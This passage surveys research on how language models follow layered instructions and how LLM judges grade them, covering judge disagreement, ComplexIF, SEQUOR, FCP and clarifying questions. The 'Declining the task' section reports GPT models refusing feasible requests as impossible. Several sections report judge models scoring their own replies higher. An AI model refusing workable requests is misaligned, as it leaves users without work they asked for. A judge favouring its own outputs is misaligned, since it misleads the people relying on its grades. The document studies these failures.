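Better grading methods also bring judges' scores closer together. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 grade one small model's replies to another benchmark. When the judges graded whole rubrics at once without giving reasons, their scores for the model ranged from 55% to 80%. When they graded each criterion separately and gave reasons, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%, which is still wide enough for the choice of judge to make a mediocre model look good.

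### Which criteria judges get wrong

Pan and colleagues sorted the criteria into four groups. Content criteria concern what the reply must include or leave out, and form criteria concern counts, layout and order. Quality covers things like clarity and whether the model finished the task, and style covers tone, language and persona. Four judges gave the correct verdict this often, in per cent:

| Criteria | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B | o3-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
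|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 72.2 | 76.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |
| Form | 67.0 | 77.6 | 87.3 | 87.5 |
| Quality | 70.8 | 75.6 | 76.6 | 84.5 |
| Style | 74.7 | 79.2 | 78.5 | 86.6 |

The choice of judge matters more than the group, but there are some sharp differences within the groups. On criteria about order, such as whether a list runs from the oldest book to the newest, GPT-4o was right 61.3% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 94.7%. All four judges scored lower on persona criteria than their average for the style group. One persona criterion is whether the model wrote like "a painfully shy 11 year old girl". People might well disagree about that too, so some of these errors may be reasonable differences of opinion.

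GPT-4o's errors on task-completion criteria, which belong to the quality group, are harder to excuse. It was right on only 66.3% of these criteria. One of them is whether the model being graded changed every "God only knows" in a text to "Nobody knows", which a program could check with a simple search.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured the same weakness directly. They had 12 models judge whether replies kept IFEval's rules and compared the verdicts with the program's. GPT-5 was right 91% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 84%. Strong models keep most of IFEval's rules, so a judge could score fairly well on plain accuracy by passing nearly every reply. A benchmark that uses a judge to count words or look for commas therefore adds errors it could easily avoid.

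### Three judges and the same replies

A benchmark's readers usually see only the scores, which combine thousands of verdicts. Xu and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge affects them. They had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B grade the same replies from 14 models to the 1,471 ComplexIF tasks that have rubrics. These are the all-or-nothing scores for five of the models, in per cent:

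| Graded model | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0 | 73.3 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0 | 71.7 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8 | 68.1 | 69.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61.5 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 55.3 | 48.0 | 55.5 |

On average, a model's score differed by 7.1 points between the most lenient judge and the strictest. GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13 of the 14 models, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient for 12. A task has nearly seven criteria on average, so a judge that fails one more criterion in a hundred can fail up to seven more tasks in a hundred.

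Any two judges gave the same verdict on 93% to 95% of the criteria they graded, but they would agree on about 85% by chance because about 90% of the criteria pass whichever judge grades them. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53 to 0.64. Each judge graded all of a task's criteria in one call, which was less accurate in RubricEval than grading each criterion separately, so separate grading might have brought the judges closer.

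The judges ranked the 14 models in almost the same order, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 between their rankings (1 would be an identical order). Xu and colleagues suggest that disagreements over single criteria average out across thousands of criteria. A judge that is equally strict with every model also lowers all the scores together, so the order stays the same.

A grading model's favouritism towards its own replies wouldn't average out. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored its own replies to medical questions about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after adjusting for how strict it was in general. The tiny Gemma 3 4B scored its own nearly 11 points higher. IFEval's rules leave less room for favouritism, and only two of the 12 judges showed a clear bias towards their own replies there. Taking a majority vote among judges from different makers reduced the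 bias but didn't remove it.

Xu and colleagues looked for such a bias in GPT-OSS 120B and found no clear sign of one. It scored itself 2.8 points higher than the other judges did, but it gave an even larger bonus, 3.9 points, to the unrelated Qwen3.5 4B. They didn't report the same check for Claude Opus 4.6, which was also both a judge and a graded model. It scored itself and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 8 points higher than the other two judges did on average, but the two Gemini models only about 5 points higher. This could be favouritism, but it may have another cause, because the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 6.5 extra points, roughly the same as the unrelated Gemma 4 12B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks above Gemini 3.1 Pro only when Claude Opus 4.6 is the judge.

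### When judges make the same mistake

A ranking could be wrong even if all the judges agree on it, because they may make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, looked for shared mistakes in 5,003 verdicts with human labels. They compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. On criteria scored on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for grammar, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labelers. Where Jev was most confident but wrong on these criteria, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Combining the judges' votes never clearly beat the best single judge.

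Many of those mistakes were on items that had also divided the human raters, so the correct answer was uncertain. Judges seem to have less trouble with yes-or-no criteria that have clear labels. In Peng and colleagues' test, the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16% on the research reports and 21% on the coding records. If overlap means shared errors as a share of all errors, independent mistakes would have overlapped by roughly 4% and 7%. The judges mostly made different mistakes, but they made the same ones about three or four times as often as chance would predict.

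This matters for RubricEval because its first step drops every criterion on which the four judges agree, so a mistake that all four make never enters the test. The 96.6% accuracy of unanimous judges suggests that such mistakes are uncommon, but at that rate about half of all rubrics with 21 criteria would still contain at least one.

A rubric score can therefore support some claims much better than others. Claude Opus 4.6 beats Qwen3.5 4B by at least 18 points under all three of Xu and colleagues' judges, and a shared blind spot is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro ranges from under 2 points to 6, so comparing those two requires judges from several makers. Saying that Claude Opus 4.6 meets every requirement on 82% of tasks means little without naming the judge, because a stricter judge would lower the figure to 73%. Scores that are only a few points apart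 shouldn't be compared if they come from papers that used different judges.

Single verdicts are the least reliable. If a judge fails the parent's dinner plan on "fit for a small child", the developer of a meal-planning app should read the plan before changing anything. The verdict may be right because the noodles contain chilli, or it may be wrong because the judge overlooked the line about keeping the sauce on the side.

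## ComplexIF: meeting every requirement at once in a conversation

The parent in the dinner example put every requirement into one message, but people often spread them over several. They ask for a week of dinners, rule out nuts two messages later, and mention the word limit only after seeing a plan that is too long. They expect the final plan to meet every requirement. Xu and colleagues built ComplexIF to test whether models can do this. It has 1,245 conversations with one to three format rules each, which a program checks. Another 1,471 have rubrics averaging nearly seven items, and a judge checks most of those items.

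### Building a task backwards

A task with format rules takes five steps to make:

1. A language model takes a request from an older benchmark and strips out everything about length, layout and wording. "Describe this lamp in three bullet points" would become "describe this lamp".
2. The researchers draw one to three new rules from IFBench's list.
3. A simulated user, which is a language model playing the user, plans four to ten messages about the topic. It may not mention format, so its messages can't contradict the new rules.
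4. Another prompt has a model weave each rule into one of the messages. The first rule always goes into the opening message and any others come later. If a number or quoted phrase changes on the way, the researchers discard the task.
5. A strong model, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, plays the assistant up to the last message and then writes up to eight versions of the final reply. The task survives only if at least one version keeps every rule.

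For the rubric tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new conversations and criteria modelled on those in AdvancedIF, and the same eight-try filter applied.

The model under test receives a conversation in which the assistant's earlier replies are already written, and it writes only the final reply. A task with $k$ requirements passes only if that reply meets all of them, whichever message they came from. Formally, the task passes if $\prod_{j=1}^{k} v_j=1$, where $v_j$ is 1 when the reply meets requirement $j$ and 0 when it doesn't.

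In one task, the user asks for a poem about nature and love in which an unquoted explanation follows every quoted phrase. Two messages later, the user adds that the last word of each sentence must be the first word of the next. In the final message, the user asks for a more "timeless and elegant" version without mentioning either rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both rules. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the first but failed the task because one of its sentences ends with "sea" and the next begins with "Sea-light", a difference few readers of the poem would mind.

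A rubric task shows a more serious miss. The system prompt describes a social media adviser called Pixel, whose knowledge stops in early 2023 and who must say so when asked about later trends. The user asks which hashtags are popular "right now in June 2024". Gemini 3.1 Pro met five of the six criteria, including the playful tone and the emoji, but it didn't admit the cutoff. It presented its advice as current, so the user had no warning against relying on it.

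### Fourteen models

These are the percentages of tasks on which each model met every requirement. The rubric scores are averages over the three judges whose disagreements came up earlier.

| Model | Format-rule tasks | Rubric tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.2 | 70.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.8 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.5 | 65.3 |
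| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2 | 71.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.6 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 23.5 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22.2 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 20.1 | 61.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 18.2 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.8 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 14.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.9 | 55.4 |

The format rules are hard to follow even one at a time. On average, the models followed 37.5% of them but met 90.6% of the rubric items. The hardest rule requires a story of 26 sentences whose first letters run from A to Z. The two Gemini models followed it in six of 62 tries, and the other twelve models never did in 369 tries.

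No model came first in both columns, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of task test complementary skills. The way they made the tasks weakens this conclusion slightly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every rubric task, had to solve each one at least once for it to pass the filter, and was one of the three judges. The format-rule tasks are less affected, because about four fifths of them came from GPT-5.4, which isn't among the 14 models.

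Passing the filter shows only that a task is possible. One success in eight attempts is enough, so even the model that solved the task might usually fail it.

### The arithmetic of compounding

A model that meets 90.6% of rubric items would complete only $0.906^{6.8}\approx 51\%$ of tasks if each task had 6.8 items and misses were independent. The 14 models completed 64.5% on average. Allowing for variation in task size raises the prediction only to about 53%, so most of the difference must come from misses clustering in the same replies, which leaves more replies with none. Completion still fell sharply with task size, from 75.7% of tasks with one to three items to 28.3% of those with 15 to 20.

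The gap between prediction and result is larger for format rules. With one rule, the models passed 33.4% of tasks. Multiplying that rate by itself predicts 11% with two rules and 4% with three, but they passed 20.5% and 12.5%. The published scores are detailed enough to show where the difference comes from:

| Calculation | Two rules | Three rules |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the single-rule rate, 33.4% | 11.2% | 3.7% |
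| Use the rate per rule in tasks of that size (40.1% and 37.6%) | 16.1% | 5.3% |
| Do this for each model, then average | 17.2% | 6.2% |
| Observed | 20.5% | 12.5% |

The second row is higher than the first because the rules in longer lists were, if anything, easier to keep. The filter probably explains this. A three-rule task passes the filter only if a strong model keeps all three rules in one reply, so lists with a very hard rule tend to be removed.

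The third row accounts for differences between models. In two-rule tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 64% of the rules and Qwen3 32B kept 26%. Squaring each rate and then averaging gives 24%, while squaring the average rate gives 20%. Vasileva's averages at the start showed the same effect.

The rest is clustering within a model's own results, which Xu and colleagues attribute to tasks in which every rule is hard to follow. Of the 1,168 tasks in this part of their analysis, 36% were solved by none of the 14 models and only 4% by all of them. Clustering accounts for about three points when there are two rules and six points when there are three, which is half of the observed score in that case.

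Strong models are not much better at combining rules. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 40.7% with one rule to 15.3% with three, and Gemma 4 31B fell from 38.6% to 12.1%, so each kept roughly a third of its one-rule rate. Only the two Gemini models kept about half.

### What reasoning adds

Letting a model reason before it answers helped more than making it bigger. Qwen3.5 27B passed 22.3% of the format-rule tasks without reasoning and 37.6% with it, while going from the 4B version to the 27B version added only about seven points. GPT-OSS 120B's score rose from 12.7% to 16.5% to 23.1% across its three levels of reasoning effort.

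Reasoning makes replies longer, mostly by adding text the user never sees. Replies from the two Qwen3.5 models that Xu and colleagues tested this way grew from about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) to between 5,300 and 6,100. GPT-OSS 120B used 767 tokens at low effort and 4,088 at high. The user waits longer and the computing costs more, but reasoning requires no extra message from the user. If each failed reply would have made the user write again, Qwen3.5 27B's reasoning saves about 15 messages per hundred tasks.

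Reasoning settings also explain part of the closed models' apparent lead in the table of 14 models. The Claude and Gemini models reasoned before answering, while every open model except GPT-OSS 120B had reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B would have come second on the format-rule tasks, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Ten turns and fifty turns

ComplexIF shows no sign that models forget a rule such as the nut ban after a few messages about something else, at least in conversations of four to ten user turns. Each additional turn raised the share of models that solved a task by half a point, which could be due to chance. Models followed rules from the opening message as often as rules from just before the end. However, the age of a rule in the opening message always equals the length of the conversation, so the design can't fully separate the effects of the two.

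It also can't show what happens before the fourth turn. Gemma 4 31B passed 51.0% of IFBench's prompts, which are single messages, but only 38.6% of ComplexIF's one-rule tasks. The other six models that Xu and colleagues ran on both tests also scored lower on the ComplexIF tasks. The two tests use different mixes of rules, so the conversation may not have caused the drop, but the first few turns could lower scores somewhat without later turns lowering them further.

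Conversations of 50 turns look different. As Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, report, accuracy falls steadily when a judge checks every reply instead of only the last. They extracted 1,446 rules from real chats, such as "all responses must be snarky", and had simulated users with various jobs and interests ask 50 questions each. A reply succeeds if it keeps every rule in force at that point. Averaged over 11 models, most of them small or mid-sized, accuracy fell as follows:

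| Rules | Fall from first to last turn |
|---|---|
| One rule throughout | 26% |
| Three rules from the start | 38% |
| One rule at first, then up to three | 63% |
| Rules added and replaced at random | 27% |

The 63% partly reflects compounding, because it compares a turn with one rule to a turn with three. But the models also did worse once the third rule had arrived than when they had received three rules at the start, so adding rules along the way seems to make the task harder in itself. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12% with a single rule but 40% when rules accumulated.

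The judge's errors lower scores further when there are three rules. In a trial, the judge, GPT-OSS 120B, recognised 98.8% of replies that broke a rule but only 88.3% of those meant to keep it. If it recognised 88.3% for each rule, a perfect model would score 88% with one rule and 69% with three. The judge may be more accurate than this, since Canaverde and colleagues checked only some of the trial replies by hand. But its errors on extra rules can't explain the 26% fall, because the number of rules there stays at one.

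Xu and colleagues suggest that much longer conversations may behave differently. But length can't be the only reason. In another SEQUOR setting, a new rule replaced the old one every five turns, and accuracy returned to its starting level each time, so it must have fallen within five turns.

A likelier reason is who wrote the earlier replies. In ComplexIF, a strong model wrote them, and in the poem task they all follow the rules, so the tested model has correct examples to follow. In SEQUOR, each model continues from its own replies, including the ones that broke a rule. Giving the same model both kinds of history would test this explanation.

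### When the user loses patience

A fixed number of turns also hides when a real user would give up. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvolIF, a benchmark that ends a conversation after three failed replies in a row. Until then, the simulated user changes the subject, returns to old topics, and adds, alters or drops rules. GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and met every requirement in 14.1 of them. Gemini 3 Pro lasted 16.4, and the other eight models between 7.9 and 11.8.

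The number of surviving conversations has to fall over time, even for a model that never gets worse, because three failures in a row will eventually happen by chance. If a model fails a share $f$ of its turns, independently, the expected length is

$$\frac{f^{-3}-1}{1-f}.$$

GPT-5 failed 27% of its turns. If those failures were independent, its conversations would last about 68 turns on average before three failures in a row ended them, more than three times the actual figure. Its failures instead came in runs. After a failed reply, its next one succeeded only 29% of the time, compared with 73% overall. The 29% is low partly because every conversation ends in three failures, but a requirement that a model can't meet is also likely to still apply on the next turn.

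Jia and colleagues report the steepest losses at turns 4–5 and 11–12, and interpret them as limits on how much complexity the models can handle. The early losses have a simpler explanation, since no conversation can end before the third turn and the weakest ones end soon after. Real conversations might also recover more often, because a parent who found nuts in the plan would say so, while SEQUOR's users never point out a broken rule and EvolIF's follow a script.

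### Up to twelve rules in one message

Three rules are too few to show how far the decline goes. Vasileva, whose results for eight rules came up at the start, used up to twelve, drawn from 36 types, in a single request for a short text. The average rate at which the 15 models kept a rule fits

$$72.0\%\times 0.922^{\,k-1},$$

where $k$ is the number of rules. Each added rule thus lowers the rate by about 8% of its value, a decline too slow to stand out in ComplexIF's range of one to three. The all-or-nothing score drops much faster, from 71% with one rule to under 4% with nine and 1.4% with twelve. GPT-5.5 was the most robust, and still kept every rule on fewer than half of the prompts once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models reached that point at three rules or fewer.

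Adding rules reduces compliance with some rules more than others. Models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only rule, and 87% of the time when there were eight or more. They linked sentences by their last and first words, as in the poem task, 86% of the time when that was the only rule, but 30% of the time across all prompts. With each added rule, compliance fell about twice as much, relative to its starting rate, for rules about the structure of the text as for rules about which words or letters to use.

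A response could also pass without showing much skill. One rule requires the sequence of sentence word counts to read the same forwards and backwards. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted, counted and revised, but failed because it was off by one word in two places. Llama 3.1 405B passed by writing three sentences and a middle one, then repeating the first three in reverse order.

Vasileva tested each of three remedies on three models. Prompting the model to plan first made no consistent difference. A second pass to check and correct the reply, or five separate attempts, raised the number of rules a model could handle by one or two at most. Five attempts helped only about two fifths as much as they would have if they were independent, because a model tends to fail the same prompt again, which is another form of the clustering seen in ComplexIF.

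More output space helped. DeepSeek V4 Pro could handle two more rules with a larger allowance. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when it had four times as much space as the other models, so its second place isn't a fair comparison. These results fit the gains from reasoning on ComplexIF, where the models had room to work through the rules.

### Declining the task

All these scores treat a failure as a zero, whatever the model did. For one rule, a ban on a single letter, Vasileva sorted the failures by cause. These are six of the models:

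| Model | Failures | Declined as impossible | Restated the rule | Broke the rule in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 493 | 443 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 431 | 397 | 0 | 34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 50 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 146 | 28 | 46 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 288 | 1 | 52 | 235 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 511 | 0 | 0 | 511 |

When the GPT models failed, they had mostly declined to write the text, and the checker marked the response as a failure because the explanation contained the banned letter. Claude models sometimes failed by restating the rule, as in "no letter k". When Llama failed, it had always tried to write the text but used the letter.

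Vasileva deliberately included 444 impossible requests, such as one for a text that avoids the letter e and contains the word "telephone". When a required word clashed with a letter ban in this way, models usually included the word and almost never obeyed the ban. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro also declined about half of the other prompts they failed, even though a program had already removed contradictory rules from those prompts. The program removes only the conflicts that Vasileva anticipated, so the models may sometimes have been right to decline. GPT-5.5 declined 17% of the ordinary prompts it failed, which suggests that stronger models are better at telling a hard request from an impossible one.

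These zeros differ greatly in how useful the response is to the user. If two rules conflict and the model reports the conflict, the user can drop one of them, which takes one extra turn. If the rules are compatible, a refusal is usually worse than a near miss. For example, a parent can still cook from a plan with one missing cooking time, but not from a reply that the plan is impossible.

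## The product-launch email: instructions with two readings

A refusal like that is reasonable only if the requirements really do conflict, which can depend on how one reads them. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, gives the example of a prompt for a product-launch email with ten checkable instructions. They include a greeting, three sentences that each state a feature, a benefit sentence after each of those, and a body "under 7 sentences". Suppose the product is a bicycle light and a model writes this:

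| Sentence | Role | Count with greeting | Count without greeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello, cyclists! | greeting | 1 | – |
| Our new light runs for 40 hours. | feature | 2 | 1 |
| You can ride all week without charging it. | benefit | 3 | 2 |
| It weighs 60 grams. | feature | 4 | 3 |
| You'll hardly notice it on the handlebars. | benefit | 5 | 4 |
| It clips on without tools. | feature | 6 | 5 |
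| You can move it between bikes in seconds. | benefit | 7 | 6 |

If the greeting belongs to the body, the email is one sentence too long. Rewording the email wouldn't help, because the other instructions require seven sentences. If the greeting is separate, the body has six sentences and the email is within the limit. Most people probably think of a greeting as separate from the body, but the prompt leaves this unclear.

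Shashank had Claude Opus judge three models' emails, giving it the prompt and a checklist with 11 items per email. It passed all 33 items and said the prompt could be satisfied. It noted that it hadn't counted the greeting, a choice Shashank considers defensible, but it didn't report that no email could pass if the greeting counts.

### From a conflict to a question

FCP, short for Formal Context Protocol, is a method for checking AI-written work against the request. It can find this conflict before anyone has written an email:

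1. It treats an email as a series of units, which are sentences or lines, with labels such as "states a feature".
2. Language models that can't see one another's work each translate the instructions into formal rules about the labels.
3. A solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, looks for any series of labelled units that obeys all the rules.
4. If there is none, the solver reduces the rules to a minimal set that still conflicts.

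For the email, the core of the problem is simple arithmetic. If $g$, $f$ and $b$ are the numbers of greeting, feature and benefit sentences, the literal reading requires

$$g\ge 1,\qquad f=3,\qquad b=3,\qquad g+f+b\le 6,$$

which is impossible because the sum is at least 7. Without $g$ in the last condition, the sum is exactly 6. The solver proved the conflict in 12 seconds and traced it to six of the ten instructions. Because the set is minimal, relaxing any one of the six would make the email possible.

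The formal rules can also have loopholes. In an early run, the solver found an email that satisfied the rules but whose closing lines also served as benefit statements. No real email does this, so Shashank added a rule that a closing line can't have a second role.

FCP compares two translations of the same instruction to find out what to ask the user. Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of emails that the two translations accept, and let $K$ be the emails that obey all the other instructions under both. FCP looks for an email that is in $K$ and in exactly one of $A$ and $B$. The bicycle email qualifies if only one translation counts the greeting. The user could then see that email and answer one question, such as "Is this short enough?" If the answer is yes, the greeting is separate, and if it is no, the user has to relax one of the instructions.

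Restricting the search to $K$ avoids pointless questions. Shashank found four disputes when comparing the translations one instruction at a time, but two arose only for emails that broke another instruction.

This comparison works only if the translations differ. One of Shashank's programming tasks involved a gift card with a $500 limit and a $5 bonus for loading $100 or more. The prompt didn't say whether the bonus counted towards the limit. Both translating models assumed it did, and so did the three models that wrote the code. FCP therefore certified all three programs on a rule they broke under the literal reading. Shashank then added a translator instructed to choose the interpretation the others hadn't. Across ten programming tasks, this removed the three false certificates but also withheld 12 of the 87 correct ones.

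A simpler method may find as many ambiguities as FCP. Shashank also used 20 short programming problems, each with three versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. A model simply told to ask before coding asked a question on 56 of the 60 altered versions and on only one of the 20 originals. FCP asked a question backed by the solver on 34 of the 53 altered versions it managed to review. So on short requests, FCP's advantage is that it can prove there is a problem, rather than that it notices more of them.

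### The same emails, 100% or 0%

Suppose the three models' emails all resemble the one about the bicycle light. If the greeting is separate, each email meets all 11 checklist items and the all-or-nothing score is 100%. If the greeting counts and nothing else is wrong, each email meets 10 of 11 items, so the per-item score is 91% and the all-or-nothing score is 0%. A perfectly accurate judge could give either result, so the grader has to choose a reading before marking any email.

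Agreement between judges wouldn't show which reading is right. When two models labelled the sentences in Shashank's test, they differed on only one of 189 decisions. But they agreed on two labels that didn't match the reference labelling, and one of those changed a verdict.

Tests that a model writes for its own work also depend on how it interprets the instructions. In another of Shashank's tasks, a shop offered free shipping from $50 and also required that adding items never lower the amount charged. With shipping, a $49.99 basket cost $54.98, while a $50.00 basket cost $50.00, so the two rules conflicted. Three models detected the conflict and resolved it in three different ways. Each model's program passed all the tests that the model had written for it to pass, but failed up to 212 of the 745 tests that another model had written.

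For the email, the rubric could state that the body has at most six sentences, "not counting the greeting". The rubric's writer could instead accept both readings, or ask the user which one they meant and record the answer. If the rubric counts the greeting, it also needs a criterion that rewards a model for reporting the conflict. Otherwise an honest reply and a careless one both score zero, as with the impossible requests in Vasileva's test.

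### What the developers want

OpenAI's rule on the letter and spirit of instructions has the highest authority in the *Model Spec*, so neither users nor companies can switch it off. Under the October 2025 text, the model should consider implicit goals, look for conflicts that nobody has pointed out, and resolve them according to the overall purpose of the request. Under a related rule, the model should assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions.

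One of OpenAI's examples is a chatbot for a recipe app. A user asks it for sports news, which the app developer's instructions don't explicitly forbid. OpenAI still wants the model to steer the user back to cooking, because the request goes against the spirit of those instructions.

The rule also limits how far a model may go beyond the wording. It shouldn't pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically imply. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest how to approach the colleague, but it must not contact the colleague itself. It should ask for confirmation before a potentially harmful action if the user may have made a mistake.

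For the launch email, this guidance favours leaving the greeting out of the count, since a reasonable person wouldn't ask for something impossible. The model could state that assumption in one line. If the user then insisted that the greeting counts, OpenAI would want the model to tell the user that it can't follow every instruction, and to follow the ones it can.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates to the document, in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries mostly concern teenagers, and the second also mentions clearer guidance on false premises. Neither mentions a change to the rule on letter and spirit. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* repeated that when instructions conflict, the model should prioritize the letter and spirit of the higher-authority instruction. That rule helps when a company and a user disagree, but not with the email, where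 all ten instructions come from the same person.

Anthropic's constitution, which Askell and colleagues describe as crucial to Claude's training, also covers reading instructions too literally or too liberally. In a post about the document, Anthropic says it generally prefers broad principles to specific rules because rules, though they make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test, can work badly in situations nobody anticipated.

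### Testing models against their developers' rules

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow documents of this kind. The researchers used 46 statements from OpenAI's *Model Spec*, 49 from Anthropic's earlier constitution and 23 from Google's rules for a chatbot called Sparrow. GPT-4.1 wrote prompts to test each statement, and the researchers kept 20 per statement. Sixteen models answered the prompts, and judges decided whether each reply complied with the statement.

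The main measure tests each company's model against that company's own document, using that company's own judge. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. The ranking means little, because the three documents contain different requirements. Ahmed and colleagues also chose prompts that would produce a mix of compliant and non-compliant replies, so the scores don't show how often models break the rules in everyday use.

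These averages cover all the statements, so they don't isolate the rule on letter and spirit. One statement is more informative. OpenAI wanted its model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice, with a disclaimer about its lack of expertise. Several models responded to an emergency with CPR instructions, and the judges marked these replies as violations, even though CPR could save the person's life.

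Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges followed the statement's narrow wording instead of its intent, and that the statement needed to be more precise. The test may have encouraged this, because each judge saw a single statement with a few examples but not the separate rule on how to interpret it. A human grader given the same page might also have marked the CPR instructions as failing.

The judges had an easier time with a statement about how to refuse requests, which called for a brief apology and usually no more than one sentence. Claude models did badly on it because their refusals were longer and sometimes sounded judgmental. In September 2025, OpenAI replaced that style with one meant to be more helpful and transparent, so a model that followed the old statement perfectly would no longer be refusing requests the way OpenAI wanted.

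### Literal Lisa and Pragmatic Pia

Even a well-chosen reading won't suit every user, because some people leave out only what is obvious and others leave out things that matter. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to tell these two kinds of speaker apart. In their game, a model builds structures from coloured blocks for two speakers. Each speaker gives 20 instructions, 12 of which omit either the colour or the number of blocks. The natural guess is to repeat the colour or number from the previous structure. This guess is always right for "Pragmatic Pia", but it is right in only four of the 12 cases for "Literal Lisa". After each attempt, the model sees what the speaker wanted.

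In the first experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Their ratings stayed high when an instruction was complete, whoever gave it. When a detail was missing, GPT-5.1's average rating was 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia. The difference was 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1's ratings evidently reflected the greater risk of Lisa's omissions.

In the second experiment, the models could ask one clarifying question per instruction instead of rating their confidence. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question cost 5. If a guess is right with probability $p$, it earns on average

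$$10p-10(1-p)=20p-10,$$

while asking and then building correctly earns 5. Guessing is therefore better only when $p$ is above 75%. The ideal is to ask Lisa about every missing detail and never to ask Pia. Over the 24 incomplete instructions, that would earn 180 points, compared with 120 for always asking and 80 for always making the natural guess. A real player would earn somewhat less than 180, because it first has to find out which speaker is which.

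None of the models came close to this pattern:

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1, whose confidence had depended most on the speaker, asked almost no questions. Gemini asked about nearly every missing detail, including those it could have safely guessed. Claude asked Lisa slightly more often, but the experiment used only four versions of the task, so a difference of one question could easily be due to chance.

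People did adjust to the speaker. In an earlier study with the same instructions, half of the participants asked at least one question. Those participants asked questions about 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's, even though nobody answered.

After the confidence experiment, Bila and colleagues asked the models how the speakers differed. Pia and Lisa had left out the same number of details, and differed only in how reliable the obvious guess was. All three models found Pia easier to follow, but wrongly claimed that Lisa left out details more often. A model that makes this mistake might ask a terse but predictable user too many questions.

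Most of the benchmarks described so far couldn't detect this skill, because their rubrics set one reading per prompt, whoever the user is. The block game can, because the model should guess when one speaker uses certain words and ask a question when the other speaker uses the same words. But the game is very simple, with one kind of inference and a fixed penalty for asking questions. The models tested also date from 2025, so newer ones may adapt better.

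### "A little dimmer"

Newer models also have trouble when instructions leave out details. In *World Distillation for Scalable Device Control Benchmarking*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SynthDCB, a benchmark in which models operate simulated devices in a home, a car or a phone. They gave nine models the same tasks in eight styles of wording. A task might read "For Bedroom Lamp 1, set brightness to 20%" in the template style and "Make the bedroom light a little dimmer" in the implicit style.

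On average, the models did best with direct, explicit wording, and irrelevant asides made little difference. Implicit wording caused a sharp drop. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed about 81% of tasks with the template and about 45% with implicit wording, a drop of 36.3 percentage points.

Part of that drop comes from which reading the grader uses. It still checks for the original target, such as 20%, even though "a little dimmer" doesn't specify it. A model that dims the lamp to 30% could fail even if the user would be happy. Partial scores fell less, by 22.8 points for device settings and 14.4 points for answers to questions, so Astra often still did some of what the user wanted. To measure how well Astra understood the implicit requests, the grader would have to accept any reasonable brightness.

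A small misreading can greatly lower a score, as in another set of SynthDCB tasks, where the model has to list all the devices that fit a description. Astra succeeded only 4.3% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the older GPT-5.6 Terra. In 129 of Astra's 132 failures, the list was correct, but the model had also submitted the result of an intermediate lookup as a separate answer. For example, a model asked to list the lamps brighter than the one in the hall might also report the hall lamp's brightness. The instructions called for exactly one answer per question, so the failures are fair under the literal reading. If the grader had ignored the extra answers, Astra would have scored about 98%.

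## RegretBench: counting the cost of clarifying questions

A model could avoid many of these misreadings by asking what the user means by "a little dimmer", though asking takes the user an extra turn. Counting these extra turns isn't enough to compare models, because a low count can mean either that a model understood the request or that it guessed wrong.

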